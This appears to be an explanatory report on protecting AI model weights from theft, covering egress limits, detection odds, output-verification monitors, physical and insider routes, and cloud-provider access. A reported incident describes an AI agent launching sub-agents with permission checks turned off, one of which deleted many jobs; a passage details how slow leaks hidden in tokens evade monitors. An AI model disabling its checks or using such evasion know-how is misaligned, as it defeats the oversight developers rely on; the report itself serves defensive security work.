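The compression term is the fraction of the file's size that remains after compression, since the researchers set it to 1/32 and multiply by it. They describe it as a reduction in size, which suggests a number like 32.

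To succeed, the thief has to escape notice on every one of those days. If the defender has a chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, then:

chance of success = (1 − p)^T

If a theft has a 5% chance of being caught each day, a one-day theft succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-day theft 60% of the time, and a 100-day theft 0.6% of the time.

Brown and his co-authors applied the formula to a model roughly like GPT-4, which they took to have 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They set p at 0.1%. They also assumed that the thief could use at most a tenth of the data going to 0.2% of the service's users, because a larger share of fake accounts would attract suspicion. Their assumptions give these results:

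| What each user receives per day | Thief can send per day | Time for the full file | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Ten pages and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |

The bottom row fits their claim that compression cuts the time a theft takes from months to days. For a service that sends only text, compression cuts that time from 16 years to six months.

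The chances of success are high mostly because p is low. If p were 5%, the 188-day theft would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts, while the 3.7-day theft would still succeed 83% of the time. The researchers did not measure p, which they call "highly situational". They chose a low value because they expected attackers to adjust their activity to stay hidden.

### Faster thefts are easier to see

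The formula uses the same p however fast the thief sends data, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. A large flow is easier to notice than a small one, and Rinberg writes in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a thief has to trade stealth against volume. If p were constant, thieves would always do best to send as fast as they could, since fewer days would mean fewer chances of detection.

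If p instead rises in proportion to the amount sent each day, and is 5% at 100 GB a day, a thief taking 1 TB at that speed needs ten days and has a 60% chance of success. At 10 GB a day, p falls to 0.5%, the theft takes 100 days, and the chance of success is 61%. At 1 TB a day, it is 50%. Speed would then make little difference to the odds of detection, and the main benefit of an egress limit would be more time to respond. If the monitor ignores everything below some threshold, a slow thief is less likely to be caught than a fast one.

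The formula also treats detection as the end of the theft, but someone still has to cut the connection. If that takes R days, the thief only has to stay hidden until R days before the end:

chance of success = (1 − p)^(T − R), or 100% if T is no longer than R

If a theft has a 5% chance each day of setting off an alarm, and defenders take 58 hours to respond, as Capita did, a ten-day theft succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 60% if they respond immediately. A theft that takes only a day and a half always succeeds under that delay, even if the alarm goes off in the first minute, because it finishes before they respond.

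A reader of Rinberg's post objected that nobody could use the full egress limit, because someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed but replied that the limit is a backstop that holds whether or not anyone notices.

A patient thief could avoid such failures by using only the part of the limit that customers don't need. If customers need 100 GB a day and the developer sets the limit at 200 GB to cover busy periods, a thief can take 100 GB a day and will have 1 TB after ten days. With a limit of 110 GB, the same theft would take 100 days. A thief who took more each day would cause failures, but online services also fail for ordinary reasons, and engineers would probably look for a bug before they suspected a theft.

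### How long intruders stay hidden

Nobody has published a value of p for an AI developer, but there are good figures for how long intruders go undetected in company networks generally. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated for its clients in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone discovers them, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that gives its operators lasting access, lasted an average of 393 days.

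If the chance of discovery were the same every day, a median of 14 days would correspond to a p of 4.8%. Here is what the dwell times imply for a theft of weights:

| Kind of intrusion | Time until discovery | Implied p | Success of a 1-day theft | 10-day theft | 100-day theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 14 days (median) | 4.8% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) | 0.57% | 99% | 94% | 57% |
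| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) | 0.25% | 99.7% | 97% | 78% |
| Brown and co-authors' assumption | – | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A p of 5% is therefore about right for an ordinary intruder and much too high for a spy. The 0.1% that Brown and his co-authors assumed is lower than any of Mandiant's figures imply, but not absurdly so. A spy's chance of success would fall to a half if the theft took 122 days, which would require limiting the transfer to about 8 GB a day for a 1 TB model or 41 GB a day for a 5 TB one.

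These conversions are rough. Dwell time starts when the intruder breaks in and includes weeks when the intruder may do little, so an intruder moving terabytes should be easier to spot. But Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. AI developers probably watch their networks more closely than the average company, but they may also face more capable attackers.

North Korean IT workers get hired under false identities, usually as remote contractors, which makes them insiders with legitimate accounts. They went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, as long as the spies who broke in from outside. An insider who steals over the network may therefore be no easier to notice than a remote attacker.

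Mandiant also reported that companies were the first to find evidence of an intrusion in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told the company in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%. Most of the famous terabyte thefts became known because the thieves announced them, so those cases make companies look worse at detection than they are. But announcements also shorten the typical dwell time. Attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, whereas a spy who wanted a model's weights would keep quiet. An outsider's warning might also come too late, for example from someone who had found the stolen model in use.

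Even afterwards, a company may not be able to tell what left its network. Many keep logs of network activity for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, writes in his summary of the *M-Trends 2026* findings that such companies can't tell how a break-in happened or how far it went when the intruder has been inside for more than a year. He recommends sending logs to central storage and keeping them much longer.

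BRICKSTORM's operators install it on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and VPN appliances, which usually can't run detection software. A developer that enforces an egress limit by counting outgoing bytes on a border device is therefore relying on the kind of machine that spies prefer to take over, which is a reason to put a separate meter on the cable, as Greenblatt proposed.

### What a monitor can look for

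An inference server is easier to monitor than most computers because it only takes in questions and sends out answers in a consistent format. Brown and his co-authors therefore think simple inspection of its traffic could reveal anomalies. But they add that a language model's use of computing resources varies a lot from moment to moment, which could hide an intruder's activity.

The simplest check is to monitor the total volume of outgoing traffic. A sudden extra terabyte would stand out, but a slow theft might not, because legitimate traffic also grows. Google's API traffic rose by more than a third in one quarter of 2026. A site that sends 2.1 TB a day and grows at that rate adds about 7 GB to its daily traffic every day, so a thief who sent 10 GB a day would raise the total by only as much as a day or two of growth. The developer can do better by comparing the data that leaves with its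 records of the answers it sent, since the two should match however fast the service grows.

Traffic to unusual destinations is another sign of theft. Security teams have traditionally kept lists of known attacker addresses and files. Kutscher says these lists are no longer enough, because attackers change their infrastructure quickly, and advises companies to look for departures from normal behavior, including unusual bulk operations. An inference server that contacts an unfamiliar address is clearly suspicious, but checking destinations does little against a thief who poses as a customer, because the service is supposed to send data to customers.

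The content of the traffic can also reveal a theft, because weights don't look like language. Adam Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) proposes running all outgoing data through a small language model to measure the text's perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts it. Ordinary answers should score low and weights written out as text should score high, so the developer could flag or block anything above a set level. The small model takes little compute compared with the large one, and it can check the data afterwards so that customers don't have to wait.

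Karvonen argued that such a filter could tolerate many false alarms. If 1 GB a day left without any filtering, a thief would need 2,000 days to take the 2 TB that Karvonen assumed for GPT-4. If the developer let out 100 MB a day of flagged answers, the theft would take 20,000 days. This approach works well for a small service, but for one that sends 1 TB of text a day, 1 GB is a thousandth of the traffic, so the filter could wrongly flag only one answer in a thousand before the developer had to start blocking real customers.

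The filter has to run before the developer compresses its answers, because well-compressed text looks random and would trigger it. Compression against a weak model already provides some of the same protection, because raw weights would compress badly and use up the daily allowance quickly. Karvonen also expected images and audio to be harder to filter.

A more serious weakness is that stolen data can be hidden in ordinary-looking text. People have long known how to do this, and a filter that only checks whether the text reads naturally can miss it. To catch it, the developer needs to know whether the model would really have written that text.

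### Checking answers against the model

Rinberg, Karvonen and three colleagues published a way to detect data hidden in a language model's answers in November 2025. The program running the model draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same question, weights and seed should produce the same answer. If an intruder alters that answer to carry hidden data, it will no longer match the one the seed should produce.

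Their system has three parts:

1. A gateway between the inference servers and the customers records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random and reruns them on a trusted copy of the model.
3. The security team investigates when the answers differ too much.

Rerunning an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the server can process a finished text all at once instead of token by token. The developer also needs to check only a small share of answers. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day sends about 330 million answers. If 1% of them carry hidden data, a random check of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one that does, and a check of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

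But honest answers don't always match exactly, because the tiny numerical differences that can garble compressed text also sometimes change which token the program picks. In the researchers' experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. The researchers therefore score each token by how plausibly an honest run with the same seed could have produced it, check whether it was among the model's most likely choices, and class it as safe, suspicious or dangerous.

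The researchers tested this on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and calculated how much data an attacker could hide, at most, in tokens the check would accept. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what could otherwise leak, while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. That slows a theft more than 200-fold, so one that would have taken two days would take over a year. In the formula, stretching a one-day theft to 200 days lowers a spy's chance of success from 99% to 32%, even if the check never raises an alarm. The researchers expect real leaks to be slower still, because their calculation assumes an ideal attacker.

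Checking 1 TB of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, would produce 50 million false flags at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The security team can't investigate that many. The paper leaves open how to combine flags across answers, because that depends on how the thief spreads the data.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, first tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised false alarms in at least 98% of their sequences of 250 normal answers and completely missed the simpler of their two simulated attacks. The 2025 work had not recommended this policy, but the result shows why token scores alone don't make a usable alarm.

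Their alternative adds up evidence over time. The monitor's score starts at 1, and an alarm sounds if it reaches 200. An answer that differs from the rerun in a way that is rare in normal operation can raise the score, and any other answer can lower it. The researchers proved that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs, provided normal traffic keeps resembling the traffic they used to set it up. A slow thief who leaves only a faint trace in each answer can still leave a clear one across hundreds of answers.

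In tests on four open models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every case of the simpler attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It did less well against an attacker who knew the seed. On two of the models it always caught the fastest of these leaks, but on the other two it caught almost none of them within 250 answers. On those two, about 1.7% of honest tokens differed from the rerun, compared with about 0.5% on the others, and this noise made leaks easier to hide. Both of the noisier models are mixture-of-experts models, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the researchers caution that four models are too few to show that the design is responsible.

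The leaks that escaped detection were very slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At that rate, a thief who used every answer from a service that sends 1 TB of text a day would need roughly a year to leak 1 TB of weights. A heavily compressed copy could take a couple of months or less. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that keeping leaks this slow may be enough to protect against bulk theft, but does not protect small secrets.

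The monitor must also learn what normal differences look like during a period when the developer knows the server is clean. If an intruder is already leaking data by then, the monitor will learn to treat the leak as normal. Spies stay hidden for a median of four months, so a developer can't assume that last week's traffic was clean. The developer could set up the monitor on freshly installed machines, but would have to repeat this whenever it changed the model, hardware or software, or when customers began asking different kinds of questions.

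Rinberg and his colleagues list several other conditions. An intruder who takes over the inference servers must not be able to take over the verification server too. They suggest isolating the verification server almost completely, which is practical because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. The records must be complete and safe from tampering, and the intruder must not be able to control the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. They don't count information hidden in the timing of messages. Their check detects a theft but doesn't stop it, although a developer could hold back answers that fail and generate them again.

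The check's main limitation is that it covers only answers that leave through the gateway, not a stolen backup or a drive carried out of the building.

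## What could someone with physical access carry out?

Someone who carries the weights out of a building on a drive bypasses every network defense, and the size of the weights barely slows the theft. Getting a readable copy is harder.

### How much a small device holds

The microSD card, which is about the size of a fingernail, is the smallest storage device in common use. SanDisk and other makers sell cards that hold 2 TB, enough for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB. Larger devices hold far more, going by their makers' specifications:

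| Device | Capacity | Copies of a 1 TB model | Copies of a 5 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| microSD card (SanDisk) | 2 TB | 2 | None (one copy needs 3 cards) |
| Portable drive (Crucial X10) | 8 TB | 8 | 1 |
| Data-center drive (Solidigm D5-P5336) | 122.88 TB | 122 | 24 |
| Data-center drive (Kioxia LC9) | 245.76 TB | 245 | 49 |

Solidigm announced its drive in late 2024, and Kioxia followed in July 2025. One version of the Kioxia drive is roughly as long and wide as a large phone. At 4 bits per parameter, a model would need about 490 trillion parameters to fill it, 175 times as many as Kimi K3 has. Models would have to grow by a similar factor before their size alone prevented someone from carrying the weights out.

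At 150 MB per second, about the fastest a 2 TB card can write, copying 1 TB takes 1.9 hours and copying 5 TB takes 9.3 hours. The portable drive writes at up to 2 GB per second, which cuts those times to about 8 and 42 minutes. Real copies take longer because most small drives slow down during a long write. Even so, copying takes hours at most, while sending the same amounts out under an egress limit of 100 GB a day would take 10 and 50 days. Someone who removes a drive that already holds the weights doesn't have to copy anything on the spot.

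### Why a stolen drive may be useless

Developers encrypt stored weights, so a technician who pulls a drive from a properly encrypted server gets terabytes of data that can't be read without the key. This is the main reason physical access alone is much less useful than it seems. RAND (2024) recommends at least 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a separate management system, from the second of its five security levels upward.

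A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so no limit on traffic is tight enough to hold it back. According to RAND, side channels (unintended signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions) can leak a key, though many experts consider them too slow to leak a full set of weights. Once the encrypted file is outside, the size of the weights no longer protects them, and their security depends on how well the developer guards the key.

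Physical access can also help an attacker get the key. RAND warns that encryption alone can't keep out someone who can touch the machine, because they can leave a device or program that records a password or key the next time a legitimate user logs in. Attackers posing as overnight janitors installed such recorders on computers at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. Because the theft then has two stages, the defender can find the device between them, so RAND's third level calls for thorough sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices, for example every month.

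### Protecting the weights while the model runs

A server has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a running machine holds a readable copy in its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent even the machine's owner from reading the data it processes. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, and the developer's systems release the decryption key only after a cryptographic signature confirms that the machine is genuine and running approved software.

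The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 they considered it immature and not ready for production. On NVIDIA's H100, the company's first graphics processor (GPU) with the feature, it encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU but not data in the GPU's own memory. That memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, where NVIDIA considers it hard to tap.

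Researchers have since shown that physical access can defeat the main processor's part of the scheme. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The chips encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, and this repetition reveals information. On Intel machines, the team recovered the keys that processors use to prove they are genuine, which would let a compromised machine pass the check. On AMD machines, it recovered secret signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine. The attack also weakens NVIDIA's protection, which relies partly on the processor's check.

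The attack requires physical access to the hardware and a high level of control over the machine's software, so an ordinary technician could not carry it out. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop this kind of physical tampering. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a cloud provider's remote administrators, but considerably less well against a provider that attacks its own servers.

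### Ports, doors and supervision

A developer can also remove the means of copying. One arrangement RAND accepts at its third level is an isolated room where engineers may work freely on the weights. The computers there have no network connection, external connections such as USB and Bluetooth are disabled, and security staff make sure that no storage devices go in or out. This relies on people being able to carry away only a little in memory or on paper. RAND notes that it may become harder over time to be sure that nobody is carrying any digital equipment, and devices as small as the 2 TB card add to that difficulty.

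Its physical safeguards get stricter with the kind of attacker they are meant to stop:

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Guarded data centers, logged visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders and devices |
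| SL4 | Most operations by leading cyber powers | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Supervision of everyone inside, routine inspection of devices, most communication disabled in hardware |

These safeguards are only useful if the weights stay inside the data center. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights, which a developer can keep on a few secured servers, with research ideas, which spread through conversations and documents. But in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the lead author of the SL5 draft, mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out as early as its second security level. A thief who finds the weights on a laptop doesn't need to enter a data center,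 only to get past the laptop's encryption.

In the same talk, in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This was her impression from working with the companies, none of which publishes its level, and they have had well over a year to improve since. If she was right, most of them had yet to ban devices near the machines and supervise everyone inside.

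### How likely RAND thought each route was

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes estimates of how likely various attackers are to succeed by each route, based on interviews with security experts. Seven of the routes are physical. Three of the five routes that work through people also matter here, because a recruited employee may already have a pass to the building:

| Route | Criminal groups and insiders | Leading cyber powers, standard operation | Strongest states, top priority |
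|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Planting a portable device, such as a USB stick | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Access to devices elsewhere, such as a laptop at home | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Defeating digital locks, cameras and alarms | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Breaking into security hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
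| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

A frontier developer's chance of losing its weights should be lower than these numbers. The experts assumed a target with the security of an average tech company, except where the route consists of beating a specific defense. They also counted an attack as a success if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. Each column gives the score of the attacker best suited to each route, so a group that includes both hackers and disgruntled employees gets the employee's score for one route and the hacker's for another.

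For criminal groups and insiders, the experts gave tricking an employee into handing over access a chance above 80%, and the same to widening a foothold the attacker already has. They put direct access to machines at 40 to 60%. The experts therefore favored the remote attacker for getting in, but their scores don't cover removing several terabytes afterward, where size matters and the person in the building has the advantage. The physical scores are also less reliable. RAND reports that experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very varied answers about physical attacks and recruited staff, partly because academics seldom study either.

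Some of the more dramatic kinds of physical attack have already happened. RAND cites a Chicago data facility where masked attackers overpowered a guard in 2007 and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, and nothing suggests the thieves wanted the data on the hardware. In Myanmar, the armed forces sent soldiers into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. U.S. government bodies have made public more than 20,000 data breaches, nearly 12% of which involved some physical element, though that category may be broader than RAND's.

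### Greenblatt's building

Greenblatt's 2024 post for Redwood Research proposed a data center designed to stop people from carrying things out. It would have a single entrance for staff, electricity and data cables, thick concrete everywhere else, and a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Once training began, nothing would leave except people, and guards would search each of them and scan them with metal detectors or X-rays. Inside, staff would move in groups of five and watch one another.

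Greenblatt's rule that only people leave would require the operator to keep or destroy every broken drive on site. Data centers replace failed parts all the time, and RAND lists discarded storage devices among the common ways attackers get at data. Greenblatt expected that maintenance might require few enough visits to keep the searches affordable. He conceded that scanners could miss storage devices that contain no metal, but thought it was still worth forcing a thief to use something exotic.

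Groups of five are a defense against recruitment. Suppose one employee in a hundred would help a thief, independently of the others. The chance that everyone would help is then 1 in 10,000 for a pair and 1 in 10 billion for a group of five. Members of real crews are not independent, since the same supervisor may pick them all, the same agency may approach them all, and people who watch each other every day stop watching closely. The rule still helps a great deal against a lone employee, and RAND's experts expected bribes to produce lone thieves fairly often.

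Greenblatt listed the methods that would remain: drilling through the walls, having staff smuggle storage out despite the searches, and even hiding a small robot in the building during construction to drill its way out later with the data. He thought forcing a thief into such schemes would be a big win.

He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to defeat such a building, which leaves a 75% chance that the network would remain a feasible route or that closing it would be expensive. He gave only 60% to the weaker claim that the limits would be a useful line of defense. Because frontier models have stayed far smaller than he assumed, the 25% now looks too high for a popular public model. It may hold up better for a model that only the developer's staff use, because the limits would have to allow less traffic.

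The building's security also depends on the developer owning the site and being able to close it off. Many models run in data centers owned by cloud companies, which have many other customers and their own guards.

### Insiders who took terabytes home

The largest documented case involves the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) and Harold Martin, who had access to classified systems while working for a series of private contractors, the last of them Booz Allen Hamilton. The FBI searched his Maryland home in August 2016 and found classified documents in the house and in his car. In a court filing that October, prosecutors wrote that agents had seized thousands of pages and dozens of computers and storage devices, which held about 50 TB by a conservative estimate. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defense information and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

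The thefts ran from the late 1990s until his arrest, according to the plea. That is about 7 GB a day if the 50 TB is spread over 20 years. The 50 TB covers everything on the devices, though, and the government did not say how much was classified, so he could have taken much less from work. Even a tenth of the total would be the size of one 5 TB model.

Exit searches did not catch Martin. A judge's 2018 ruling in his case describes messages from a Twitter account that investigators connected to him. He had sent them shortly before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered stolen NSA hacking tools online. Politico later reported that the messages had gone to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which alerted the NSA. Prosecutors never charged Martin with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers or anyone else.

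The Central Intelligence Agency had a comparable loss in 2016, when an employee took files describing its hacking tools. An internal task force estimated that the employee took between 180 GB and 34 TB. The range was so wide because the system did not monitor what its users did. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing the files. The task force found that the employee's unit had no effective controls on removable media and that its staff shared administrator passwords. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft in 2022.

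These cases are good evidence that an insider can carry out terabytes without being stopped, even at organizations that vet their staff far more thoroughly than a technology company does. In both, someone outside the organization revealed the theft, as in most of the large network thefts. The cases are weaker evidence about a site with disabled ports and thorough searches, since Schulte's unit had not disabled its ports and neither agency searched its staff the way Greenblatt proposed. Both men could also log in and read what they took, and a technician with physical access but no login would have had a much harder time.

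### Could a cloud provider's staff reach Anthropic's weights?

Cloud providers have physical access and also control the building, so they are the hardest test of these safeguards. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Anthropic could not be keeping its own security promises. The company's policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it protects its stronger models against. But Claude models ran in many ordinary Amazon and Google data centers, and Microsoft had just joined as a provider.

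A provider controls its own cameras, door logs and network routing, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could check any of them independently. He argued that with a senior executive's backing, a provider's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to machines running Claude, and that a competent team could then extract the weights from one of them. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that one of the three companies had a team capable of this, but only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. His critics thought even this was too high, since an attempt would probably be a felony and discovery could do the provider lasting damage.

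Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys its models and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that it had made no exceptions for any of the providers, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Habryka later reported that Clinton had also pointed to a May 2025 update of the policy that excludes sophisticated insiders from the promise.

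After that answer, the argument turned to who counts as an insider. The policy defines insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, that includes a provider's executives and data-center managers. Habryka estimated that the definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed it meant 50 to 100 of Anthropic's own staff. Another Anthropic employee said he had understood the term to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and he did not think thousands of people at the partners had it. On his reading, Anthropic promises to stop theft by the provider's other staff. His impression was that it does stop them, though he said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

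Amazon says that the Nitro System, the hardware beneath its rented servers, gives its staff no way to log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine those claims. This is strong evidence that a rogue administrator or a curious technician could not do either. It is weaker evidence that a company could not do so by attacking its own hardware, because the review examined the access the system gives staff, while Habryka was worried about people who would open the machine up. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centers would need to protect models against physical attack, and he took this to mean that current ones fell short.

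Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because the controls at the partners' sites are private. Both sides could be right, since a large cloud provider's safeguards probably stop an employee who acts alone but probably wouldn't stop the provider itself. RAND's third security level, which is meant to stop insiders, avoids this problem by barring third-party services from accessing the weights and requiring machines that the developer doesn't share with other customers.

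## Does an insider with privileged access escape the limit?

A data-center technician or a cloud company may be able to take the weights without using the network. An engineer who works far from the servers faces the same egress limit as a hacker, unless the job provides a way around it, as some jobs do.

### What a job can add to a login

Permission to read the weights is different from permission to move them. An engineer who tests a checkpoint has to load it on the developer's machines but never has to send it anywhere, so the egress limit can apply without interfering with the tests. Other engineers set the limit, maintain connections that are exempt from it, or copy weights between sites as part of their work.

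Someone must be able to raise the limit as customer traffic grows. An insider with that authority could raise it from 100 GB to 10 TB a day, and sending out 1 TB would then take 2.4 hours instead of ten days. The change would probably be logged, but the log would protect the weights only if someone read it within those 2.4 hours. The usual remedy is to bar anyone who can read the weights from changing the limit, and to require at least two people for any change.

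In 2025 Anthropic described rules of this kind for the code that runs its security systems. It requires extra reviews for some changes, a cryptographic signature on each change, and a designated team for the most critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

Some systems, such as a backup service or a research group that shares large data sets, have to send out more than the limit allows, so the developer may exempt their connections. The limit then doesn't apply to anyone who can use those connections. A 1 Gbit/s link can carry 10.8 TB a day, 108 times a 100 GB daily limit. A thief who uses an existing exemption also doesn't have to change any settings, so a review of changes wouldn't reveal the theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it wanted better measurements of whether it was closing its own exceptions on time, but it didn't say how many there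 were or whether any applied to the egress limit.

### When copying the weights is the job

Developers also copy weights themselves, in quantities far above any limit that would stop a thief. Sending a 1 TB model to ten sites would take 10 TB, or 100 days' worth of a 100 GB daily limit. A 5 TB model would take 500 days' worth. During training, copying a 2 TB checkpoint to a second site every day would use 20 times the limit. These figures are assumed, since developers don't publish how often they copy checkpoints or how far, but any company that serves a large model from several places has to do something similar.

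The limit therefore needs an exception for these transfers, and the people who run them can reach both the weights and the exception. Monitoring total traffic doesn't help much here. An extra 1 TB copy of the model would raise the total elevenfold on an ordinary day with 100 GB of traffic, but by only 10% on a day when the developer sends out ten copies.

The developer does have an advantage, because legitimate copies are few and it knows the size and destination of each in advance. It can require every transfer to match an approved order, then check that the number of copies sent equals the number received. It can also encrypt each copy so that only machines at the intended site can read it, which would make an extra copy useless without the key. These measures protect well against the person who runs the transfer but less well against the person who approves new destinations or hands out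 the keys, so those roles need the same separation as authority over the limit.

Moving the weights on encrypted physical media, as the SL5 draft proposes, avoids the gap but shifts the trust to couriers.

### Copies outside the most protected zone

An egress limit protects only the copies inside its boundary. Copies elsewhere depend on the defenses of the place where they are stored, and a thief can target the least protected one. A remote attacker would have to find that copy first, whereas insiders who work with the weights usually know where the spare copies are.

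Even one developer's models can run in many places. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory shows older models still running on the company's own service and all three of its partner clouds, and some of those models need its stricter protections. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, runs on two separate Amazon clouds for classified work. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. These access restrictions make sense because Claude Gov refuses fewer requests. But the inventory doesn't show how well each site protects its files.

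Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security is unevenly developed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report. A developer that needs more chips can't always wait for the best-protected ones, and each new site adds another boundary that someone has to configure correctly.

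The limit does not protect copies of the weights kept outside the boundary where it applies. If an engineer has a legitimate reason to keep a 1 TB checkpoint on a research cluster with an uncapped 10 Gbit/s connection, the engineer could send it out in about 13 minutes, however strict the limit is at the main site. A hacker who took over the engineer's account could do the same.

### A stolen login carries the same rights

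Systems that hold the weights grant permissions to accounts, so a remote attacker who takes over an engineer's account can use an exemption or approve a transfer just as the engineer could.

Cutting the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights therefore reduces the risk of both insider and remote theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1% chance per year of gaining control of each account, through a stolen login or a bribe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least one account in a year is then 63% with 100 accounts and 18% with 20.

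Anthropic took this step as part of a company-wide effort that its security team began in early April 2026, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. It temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, which suggests that the job was large.

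The automated accounts, a newer part of the problem, belong to programs, which increasingly include AI agents that carry out long tasks for an employee. Nobody can bribe a program, but a hacker can take over its account, and the program can also do damage on its own. Anthropic now lists the risk of its own models hacking their way out of its systems alongside ordinary weight theft. So its August 2026 risk report counts weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by its models, along with sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment.

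In one incident from that report, recounted by ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, and found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Nobody has suggested that the agent touched the weights, but a thief quietly copying files would not have deleted any jobs, so Anthropic would not have had the sign that alerted it here.

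In another case from April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. The case doesn't fit neatly under either heading because the contractors worked for a supplier, but their jobs didn't entitle them to this access. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and said the contractors had not accessed any weights.

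### What the controls do to each thief

The ten notable controls in Anthropic's February 2026 report make a useful test, because the company explains in a sentence or two what each one does. Their likely effects on the two kinds of thief differ a lot:

| Control | Remote attacker with a stolen login | Insider with privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Copying takes longer | The same, unless the job gives a way around |
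| Approval by a second employee | Has to deceive the approver or take over a second account | Needs an accomplice or a believable reason |
| Ban on writing weights to outside storage | Closes a route that may bypass the network limit | The same |
| Central monitoring for unusual activity | May stand out | Harder to spot, because the job involves handling weights |
| Physical security keys for logging in | Fake login pages no longer work | No effect |
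| Approved devices only | Has to work through a company computer | No effect, since the employee has one |
| Approved software only | Can't easily run malware on that computer | Has to make do with approved tools |
| Approved network locations only | Stolen credentials fail from the attacker's own machines | Little effect |
| New login every hour for privileged cloud accounts | A stolen session soon expires | A minor nuisance |
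| Separated networks | Harder to reach the weights from a less sensitive system | Little effect if the job already gives access |

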